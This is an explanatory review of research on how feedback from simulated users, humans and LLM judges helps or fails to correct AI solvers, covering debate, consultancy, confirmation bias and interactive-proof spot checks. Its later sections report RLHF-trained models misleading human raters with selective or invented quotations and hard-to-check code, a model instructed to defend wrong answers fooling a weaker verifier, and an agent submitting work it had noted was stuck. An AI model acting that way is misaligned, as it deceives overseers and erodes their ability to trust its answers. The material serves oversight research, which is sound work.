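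A message can sound like a report of an error when it concerns a requirement the solver was never given. For *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed requirements from 545 programming tasks by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet shorten each description, usually to one sentence. In one task, the program had to calculate how long an airline passenger in a given seat waits for lunch. The short version left out the order in which the attendants serve the seats, so the solver could only guess it. A simulated user then told the solver that its program didn't follow the serving order.

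The simulated user, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saw the full question and a correct solution. Ten models from 2024 served as solvers and got up to five rounds, which ended early if the program was right. The user either wrote a paragraph, wrote a sentence, suggested changes to specific lines of code, or reworded the short question to include more of the missing details. As a baseline, the solvers criticised their own programs for five rounds with only the short question to go on. These are the average shares of tests that the programs passed:

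| Condition | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question, one attempt | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| Short question, self-criticism | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Short question, then rewordings | 28.9% | 18.3% | 69.3% |
| Short question, then sentences | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Short question, then paragraphs | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Short question, then code changes | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

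A reworded question doesn't comment on the solver's program, so its effect roughly indicates how much the missing requirements help by themselves. On APPS, code changes added 39.4 points to the self-criticism score, and rewording produced 25.5 of those points. On ClassEval, rewording produced 21.0 of 27.6 points. Most of the gain on these two benchmarks could therefore come from restoring the requirements that the researchers had removed.

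On LiveCodeBench, however, rewording lowered the score. The reworded version had to stay about as short as the original, which may have left too little room for the details. Pan and colleagues suggest that solvers sometimes recognised questions from the older benchmarks when they saw a fuller wording, which would inflate the other two figures.

Solvers did better with code changes than with the full question on APPS and ClassEval, which missing requirements can't explain. Some of that advantage comes from retrying, because the solvers had only one attempt at the full question but up to five rounds in the dialogue, with a user who had seen the solution.

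The models' rankings for code changes shifted moderately between the two settings, though Pan and colleagues report that rankings changed radically. They added up how many places each model moved and divided by the largest possible total, which gives 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones. The result for code changes was between 0.22 and 0.35, an average move of one to two places among ten models. The best models mostly stayed near the top. The largest moves, of four places, were on LiveCodeBench, which contributed only 70 tasks.

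The solvers also seemed robust to mistaken feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved its programs equally often whether or not the user's paragraph judged them correctly. But the dialogue ended as soon as a program was correct, so the mistaken comments must have praised faulty programs, and they could still have supplied details the solver lacked. The result doesn't show whether a solver would keep a correct program when a user wrongly objected to it.

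### How often people correct agents

In real sessions, users routinely correct coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

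Despite these objections, the LLM judge that labelled them gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. The most common kind of user was the one Baumann and colleagues call an expert nitpicker, who has a stable goal and meticulously corrects details. These developers chose to share their work and adopted the logging tool early, so other users may behave differently.

Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, analysed 16,000 sessions to help them build a realistic simulated user. A quarter came from SWE-chat, another quarter from a public dataset of computer use, and half from an assistant that the researchers' own organisation had deployed. About three quarters of the sessions had more than one user message, and 38.7% of those contained a correction. The corrections seemed to concern these problems:

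| Problem | Corrections |
|---|---|
| The agent lost track of earlier information | about 7,000 |
| Wrong approach | about 2,100 |
| Wrong format | about 1,900 |
| Ignored instruction | 714 |
| Invented content | 316 |

These figures are rough because Lv and colleagues searched for keywords. "Fix" and "error" each marked a message as a correction, so a request to fix an old bug or add an error message would count. "Again" was treated as a sign of lost context, so a user who wrote only "try again" would be counted in the table's top row. The search also found corrections in 2.0% of sessions with a single user message, although the researchers defined corrections as occurring only in later messages. It also missed any objection that used none of the listed words. Lost context may rank first partly because of the word list.

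Neither dataset separates hints from missing requirements, and both record only the problems that users noticed. SWE-chat gives some idea of what they missed. In 41% of its sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user saved to the project. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they wrote the code jointly with the agent. But an automatic scanner found roughly 3.2 times as many security flaws per saved line in the code from these agent-written sessions as in jointly written code, and 3.8 times as many as in code that people wrote alone. The projects and users may differ in other ways, but one would expect this pattern if people who delegate everything also check less.

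### A user who reveals requirements slowly

In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) modelled a simulated user on the expert nitpickers in SWE-chat. They took 75 tasks from three software benchmarks and gave the complete instructions only to the simulated user. The simulated user opens with a vague request and accepts any reasonable plan. Once the agent has written some code, the user raises one missing detail at a time. It can read the agent's files but can't run the program, and it doesn't know the hidden tests that decide whether the agent succeeded.

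The researchers compared this demanding user with a neutral one that supplies the requirements when the agent asks. In a published example, the neutral user handed over nearly the whole specification in its first message. They also tried two models in the role of the demanding user. The success rates were:

| Agent | Full instructions, no user | Neutral user | Demanding user, played by Claude Opus 4.7 | Demanding user, played by GPT 5.5 |
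|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

For four of the five agents, most of the fall had already happened with the neutral user. GPT 5.5 lost 18.7 points when it had to get its instructions from that user, and another 4.0 when the user became demanding. Opus 4.8 lost about 21 points and then another 6.7.

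The demanding user nearly doubled the number of exchanges, so agents received more corrections, but they did worse. The corrections may not be the cause, because the demanding user also started more vaguely and spread the requirements over more messages.

The runs with GPT 5.5 as the user make the scattered requirements a likelier cause of the fall than the extra feedback. GPT 5.5 followed the same instructions as Opus 4.7 but inspected the agents' files about 4.5 times as often, and its sessions had 1.7 times as many exchanges. If feedback did harm, success should have fallen further, but the five agents' average success rate was 21.4%, compared with 19.5% when Opus 4.7 played the user. Opus 4.8 did slightly better than it had with the neutral user. Raghavendra and colleagues think that the closer inspection gave agents a more complete set of requirements by the end.

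The drops of 4.0 and 6.7 points may not need explaining, though, since they amount to only three and five of the 75 tasks. Across all five agents, 86 of 375 attempts succeeded with the neutral user and 73 with the demanding one, a difference that could easily be chance. A better test would reveal the requirements on the same schedule in every session and vary only whether the user comments on errors.

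The failures do show what makes these sessions hard. GPT 5.5 labeled 287 failed attempts and could give each more than one label. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, and about another third were for requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. Misunderstandings made up 14%. Another 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault of the benchmark. The few remaining labels were for regressions, in which the agent broke something that had worked while handling a new request. In one session, the agent revised a program to merge lists as the user had specified for a special case, then undid that change while handling later requests.

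Even a small risk of regression adds up. Suppose a user adds twelve requirements one at a time, and each revision has an independent 1% chance of breaking each requirement the program already meets. The first requirement is exposed to eleven later revisions, the second to ten, and so on, for a total of 66 chances of breakage. The probability that all twelve remain intact is 0.99^66, or about 52%. An agent that receives all twelve at the start avoids this risk.

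This simulated user provides little evidence about hints. It is instructed to leave algorithms and internal details to the agent, so most of its corrections add requirements. It was also poorly positioned to catch the bugs. In one failed session, the agent had to let several streams of data share a connection. The user had specified the right behaviour, but in the finished program a counter of sent data stayed at zero, and a stream could keep waiting after the other side had closed. Such faults are easy to miss when only reading the code. Gandhi and colleagues trained small critics to comment on coding agents' mistakes, which is closer to what oversight requires.

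### Whether agents ask for help

A user wouldn't have to find every gap in a request if the agent asked about them. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and planted three to five gaps in each. Some requests lacked a necessary fact, such as the definition of "quick" in a request for "quick pit stops". Others were ambiguous or contradictory.

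The agent could send questions to a simulated person. If a question concerned one of the planted gaps, the reply filled it. Otherwise the reply was "irrelevant question". These are the shares of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
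| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The design makes such a steep fall likely. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without the answers, and solving a task required every answer. An agent with a 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only 13% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would do so at least once in about a third of tasks. Opus 4.6 asked about 61.2% of the gaps in the query tasks, so its low score is compatible with fairly good judgment about each gap. On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps.

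Asking about everything would solve this problem but waste the user's time. The benchmark therefore also scores precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. The best score was 57.5%, by Opus 4.6 on queries.

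The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked broad questions about the database tasks. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. Many gaps appear only during the work, so asking for all the details at the start would not have been enough. When Opus 4.6 had to write its questions without looking at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

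Training can improve this judgment. Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B for each relevant question and for the share of gaps its questions covered, with a small penalty for irrelevant or repeated questions. On new tasks, the trained model asked better questions and succeeded more often. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

An agent that asks at the right moment makes oversight easier for the user, who no longer has to find the gap. But the simulated person always had the answer, while real users may not have decided what they want. The gaps also concern what a request means, so an agent could learn to ask about all of them and still not notice a mistake in its own reasoning.

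### Expert guidance in mathematics

Two results from late 2026 came from long sessions in which a mathematician guided AI systems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Alpöge mainly contributed the direction. A simpler version of the problem had suggested combining two quite different ideas, and Alpöge led Claude to a setting in the full problem where the combination might also work. Claude then developed much of the argument, including a crucial choice about how long to make a chain of constructions. By then the work depended on an area Alpöge knew less well, and Alpöge released the proof before mastering all of it.

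Alpöge's judgment therefore could not settle whether the proof was right. That was settled by Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running the check again on all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines. The theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also found no errors. A checker can't decide whether the formal statements mean the same as the hypothesis, so Rubinstein still had to explain why they do.

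In the other case, Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and Google DeepMind, worked with Cogentic, a team of AI agents that runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. In December they proved part of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from 1984 about number systems in which whole numbers can factor in more than one way. Lean confirmed the main theorems here too.

Accounts differ on how much Pagano guided the first proof. According to the company, as reported by Radar Digital, the system made the initial discovery and the later advances under his guidance. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), the researchers pushed for an exact result once Cogentic had a weaker one, but Cogentic found the proof itself. Pagano then extracted a general method from the proof and gave it to the agents, which used it to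 prove further results. The agents also criticised each other's drafts, and AI reviewers assumed that every step was wrong until it was proved. In this account, the human contribution was to choose the direction and generalise the idea, and the AI reviewers looked for errors.

In both cases, an expert directed the work without first understanding every detail, and a computer checked the finished proof, though outside researchers have so far repeated that check only for the Riemann hypothesis. Neither case shows how much the guidance helped, because nobody has reported a run in which Claude worked on the same problem with the same computing budget but without Alpöge. Claude might have failed, or it might have found another route.

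AI systems sometimes solve open problems alone. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that Cogentic had produced six other papers in November with no mathematician involved. Those papers concern different problems, which may have been easier or harder, so they can't serve as the missing comparison.

Successes also attract more attention than failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model produced full or partial results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it attempted, or 9%. No comparable success rate exists for guided work, because nobody has counted the experts who spent weeks guiding a model without success. To measure the value of guidance, researchers would have to assign similar open problems at random to guided and unguided runs with equal computing budgets, and report every failure.

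## Tasks with no automatic check

A computer could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge did not need to master all of it first. No program can check a legal argument, a research plan or a short story in this way. When a supervisor gives feedback on such work, a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether the revision is better than the original, and either can be wrong.

The judge's mistakes do the most harm when they coincide with the solver's. Suppose a solver that rereads its own work removes 90 of 100 errors without help, and a judge overlooks 10 of the same 100. If the two sets of missed errors are unrelated, the judge will overlook about one of the ten that the solver leaves, but if the sets are identical, the judge can't distinguish a revision that fixes those errors from one that doesn't. Hints are most useful for errors the solver can't find by itself, so a judge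 that misses the same errors would give hints no credit for helping to fix them.

### Planted errors and complaints from real chats

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this in September 2026. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, along with answers by OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then rewrote each answer four times, planting a different kind of error each time:

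| Kind of error | Original answer | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect reversed | High inflation led the bank to raise rates | The rise in rates led to high inflation |
| Essential detail left out | A command deletes the inactive accounts | The command deletes every account |
| Name swapped | Use the pandas library for this table | Use the numpy library |
| Logic reversed | Continue only if the user is an administrator | Continue only if the user is not one |

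Human annotators checked 64 of these flawed answers and found that 92% were indeed wrong. For a separate set of creative writing requests, only 59% were wrong, because a story with one detail changed is often still a good story. The researchers therefore left creative writing out of their main results, so the controlled half of the study covers mostly mathematics and code, where answers are easiest to check.

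The other half uses complaints from real conversations between people and chatbots. One model searched these conversations for messages in which users corrected the assistant, objected, repeated a request or asked for clarification. A second model kept the messages that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, which were about 48% of the total. It dropped personal preferences, such as a follow-up request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A human reviewer checked a sample of 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%.

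Two solvers, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised every flawed answer twice, once with the feedback and once with only an instruction to find weaknesses and improve it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and decided whether each revision had dealt with it:

| Solver and source of feedback | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
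| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real chats | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real chats | 26% | 53% |

Every answer in the planted-error set began with a known mistake, so for that set these columns are a retry baseline and a repair rate. (The paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, which differs from its tables but implies a similar gain.) The experiment has no damage rate because the solvers never received feedback on a correct answer.

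The feedback on planted errors also went beyond a hint by stating the fix, as in "Other way around, X causes Y". On a smaller sample, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried weaker messages. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89.7% of the errors and Qwen3-8B fixed 59.5% when told only that their answers were wrong. Those rates rose to 92.8% and 65.9% when the models were told what the problem was. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's total gain came from being given the fix.

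### A judge that prefers the unfixed answer

To test whether feedback helped, researchers often ask a judge to compare a revision written with feedback to one written without it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Gemini 3 Flash's attempts to fix planted errors this way, it preferred the revision written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Both revisions had usually fixed the error, and the one without feedback may have improved something else, so the judge's preference may have been correct.

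Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. A good judge should choose the fixed version nearly every time:

| Solver and source of feedback | Cases | Judge chose fixed version | Judge chose unfixed version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
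| Gemini 3 Flash, real chats | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, real chats | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The same judge model, given the feedback, had already found that only one of the two revisions addressed the complaint. Its comparison of the two without the feedback did not reflect that difference.

When the judge compared each original answer with its flawed version, which differed in little besides the planted error, it chose the original 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the kind of error. Even if all its misses had been among the 205 hard cases, it would still have chosen the original in more than three quarters of those cases. So the judge probably knew enough to recognise these errors, but it overlooked them when the two texts also differed in many other ways.

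Style seems to be one of those ways. The solver changed facts, completeness and logic more when it had feedback, and tone and layout more when it didn't. In another experiment, Gemini 3 Flash first improved a flawed answer without feedback, then revised it again either with or without feedback. In the 123 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the flaw, the judge chose the fixed answer 34.2% of the time, although both answers had been through a round of general polishing.

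Don-Yehiya and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment by Liu, Zhang and Choi, in which a reward model scored answers written from scratch above answers that used the user's feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi concluded that such feedback is noisy, but the scoring may have been at fault instead. A developer who trained a solver on these scores would reward polish over corrections.

### Whether the solver and the judge fail on the same cases

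To test for shared blind spots, the researchers needed pairs of answers where they knew which was right, including for errors that Gemini 3 Flash could fix unaided. They used pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions in which the one made with feedback fixed the planted error and the one made without feedback did not. When Gemini 3 Flash judged these pairs, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without feedback, and 72.2% of the time for errors it needed feedback to fix.

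The 15.5-point drop is consistent with a model judging badly where it solves badly, but it could also mean that some errors are harder for any judge. Testing a second judge of similar ability from another company would help distinguish these explanations. If its accuracy fell by as much on the same cases, the cause would be the difficulty of the errors rather than a weakness specific to Gemini.

Another comparison suggests that the errors are only part of the explanation. When Gemini 3 Flash judged its own revisions of errors it had needed feedback to fix, it chose the right one 54.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% for Qwen3-8B's revisions of errors from the same group. A strong solver's failed revision may be more convincing than a weak solver's, even when both contain the same mistake. If so, choosing the right revision will get harder as solvers improve.

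A stronger judge helps when the gap between it and the solver is large enough. On Qwen3-8B's planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed answer 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when Qwen3-8B judged its own work. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better than Gemini 3 Flash at judging Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, and no stronger judge exists for the best available solver.

### Addressing a complaint and being right

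The resolution rates measure how often a revision did what the feedback asked. For planted errors, following the feedback is nearly the same as correcting the mistake, because the researchers knew the feedback was true. A real user may be mistaken, and this measure would still count obeying that user as a success. The gains from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% therefore show that feedback changes the answer in the direction the user wanted, which is weaker evidence of correction than a repair rate would be.

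Human annotators also disagreed with the measure much more on real chats. The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.81 on 94 planted errors and 0.24 on 63 real cases. Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. For example, if the human and the model each said that 89% of revisions had dealt with the complaint, they would agree 80% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed 85% of the time.

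Even a modest number of wrong labels would distort the judge's results on real chats, though. The 215 cases are pairs where the model labelled one revision a success and the other a failure, so a single wrong label can add a pair that doesn't belong. In some of these pairs, the judge may have been right to prefer the version without feedback. The 54.6% figure for planted errors is safer evidence that judges miss corrections, and the 34% for real chats may exaggerate the problem.

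Human preferences would settle the question, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that people could barely make the comparison because the answers were long, the details small and the topics too varied. Their annotators also said they could not be sure that a revision had introduced no new mistakes.

### Consultancy and debate

Other research tries to make the judge better. These experiments measure only judgement, because nobody sends an objection back to the solver for revision. They are still relevant to correction, because a supervisor must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones to know when to object and when to stop.

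In consultancy, a single model tries to convince a weaker judge of an answer. Early experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would be right only half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer, which is closer to how people use chatbots. In debate, two models argue against each other, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can expose it. Debate has worked best when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, so some of its success may come from giving the judge missing facts.

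*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, avoids this by showing the judge everything. One copy of a strong model proposes a solution, a second copy agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is right. The baseline, open consultancy, omits the second copy. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers.

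The score is macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. A review of the transcripts also recorded how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the solution for itself:

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
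| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are not statistically significant, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, debate helped mainly by leading judges to approve fewer wrong solutions. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique seems to be enough, and it takes less computation than several rounds of argument.

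The researchers propose that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and if the judge checks the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so these five pairs can't show whether each condition matters. The researchers recommend testing for both before relying on debate. But measuring whether a critic beats a judge requires correct answers, which are missing in the tasks for which one would want debate. One would have to test on checkable tasks and hope that the result carries over. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

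The critic was also as strong as the solver. Such a critic can help a weak judge, but only if people can get a strong model to criticise honestly.

### People checking a model that is usually right

Human judges face another difficulty if they already know the model's answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief one already holds and to give that evidence too much weight. Recchia and colleagues asked whether this bias undermines oversight when people know that a model is usually but not always right.

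In the first experiment, participants discussed questions on law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban with a model. Their accuracy rose from about 56% before the conversation to 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers. Reading arguments for both options beforehand did not reliably change how much they improved (final accuracy was 73% against 69%).

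The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a short trial, gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, and asked for about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the model's answer and argument first. Half also received a list of questions the model had written, which they could research to check its claims.

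| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer and argument | 53 (approximately) | 74% |
| The same, plus suggested research questions | 53 (approximately) | 73% |
| Online research with no AI | 10 | 73% |

The model's answers were again right 75% of the time, so people who each spent about 16 hours on research did no better than if they had simply accepted those answers. The suggested questions may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of them would be useful to a non-expert.

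People grew more confident in the model's wrong answers as they researched them, including the later participants, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias: a wrong argument usually contains many true statements, and people who confirmed some of them may have taken this as support for the conclusion.

The small group without AI offers some support for this explanation. Its two best members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. But its two worst scored 50% and 58%, and with ten people the spread could reflect differences in ability more than the absence of bias. A better test would show the same people the model's answer before their research on some questions and after it on others.

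Nearly every supervisor must read the solver's answer before giving a hint. They therefore start out inclined to believe it, and looking things up may strengthen that belief. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges overseeing a modern leading model did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy.

### Training on human approval

A model could also become better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a reward model to predict which answers people will like, then trains the solver to earn high predicted scores.

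Researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about the stories in QuALITY and one to solve APPS programming problems. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the share of their answers and programs that people accepted rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. On story questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, the same share rose by 18.3 points.

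The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented quotations. Their programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that the judges wrote. The programming reward directly encouraged this, because it required a program to pass only the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this requirement to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot.

Later work has cast doubt on how typical these results are. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious flaws. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, explains that the training program cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000, so the solver usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the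 story, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. When they reran the original setup, the trained solver chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason in writing, accuracy rose during training along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text, perhaps on the older model. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. The original researchers reply that many developers cut long texts in training, and that raters with little time can't read whole sources either.

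The measurements with people remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. The flawed setup does resemble a task with no automatic check, because the solver could not find the answer and the reward model could not verify it, so training could only improve the argument. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) still names the experiment as its closest predecessor. It studies invented references, which can pass for real ones unless somebody checks them.

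### Spot checks that a persuasive model can't talk its way past

If a judge may be biased and a solver persuasive, one remedy is to ignore how convincing the answer sounds and count only the checks it passes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when this is safe. In an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science, a powerful and possibly dishonest prover has to convince a limited verifier by answering its questions.

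In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser breaks the claim into J requirements, such as that a particular speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and in each round checks one at random against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly performed check misses it with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. People also make mistakes. If the organiser performs a check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

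q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the claim and the review ends. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of a false acceptance they will tolerate.

The rule works because a false claim's score doesn't rise on average from one round to the next. Each round multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise the score drops to zero. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. This holds however cleverly the model answers, as long as the bounds q and c are sound.

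The number of checks can be prohibitive. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, q̄ is 0.991, and the organiser needs

log(1/0.05) / −log(0.991) ≈ 331.4,

or 332 passed checks. A true claim also has to survive all of them. If the model answers adequately with probability at least a in every round, the guaranteed chance that the organiser accepts a true claim after K rounds is (ac)^K. Even with a = 1, 0.9 to the power of 332 is practically zero, so the theory promises nothing to an honest model.

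Checks that each catch a large share of errors work much better. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a person can pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which exposes a wrong C at least half the time. In a worked example with assumed rates of human error, five such checks keep the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and accept a right one at least 91% of the time. With a single pass of multiplying the matrices by hand, the risk of accepting a wrong product is 6.2%, because the person is more likely to make a mistake. Nobody has yet measured these error rates in people.

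Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a weaker model questioned a stronger one, though without prescribed checks or an evidence score. The first two rows show the same pair of models on two sets of questions, GPQA and the harder Humanity's Last Exam:

| Solver and verifier | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
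| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 36.9% | 73.5% |

By asking questions, Haiku distinguished right answers from wrong ones on GPQA but not on the harder set, where it accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions, Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers. It accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model.

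The guarantee applies to one fixed claim, so it covers judging an answer but not correcting it. If the solver changes its answer after an objection, the review has to start again from an evidence score of 1, and each new review adds to the overall risk of accepting a false answer. With δ = 0.05, a solver that submitted ten false versions in turn could have up to a 40% chance of getting one accepted, even if the reviews were independent. A supervisor who expects many revisions would need a much smaller δ and more checks on each version.

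The claim must also be definitely true or false, which excludes creative work, personal preferences and contested judgements. A supervisor could still apply the method to parts of such work, for instance by looking up a random sample of the citations in a legal brief. Passing those checks would show that most of the cited cases exist, but not that the brief's argument is sound.
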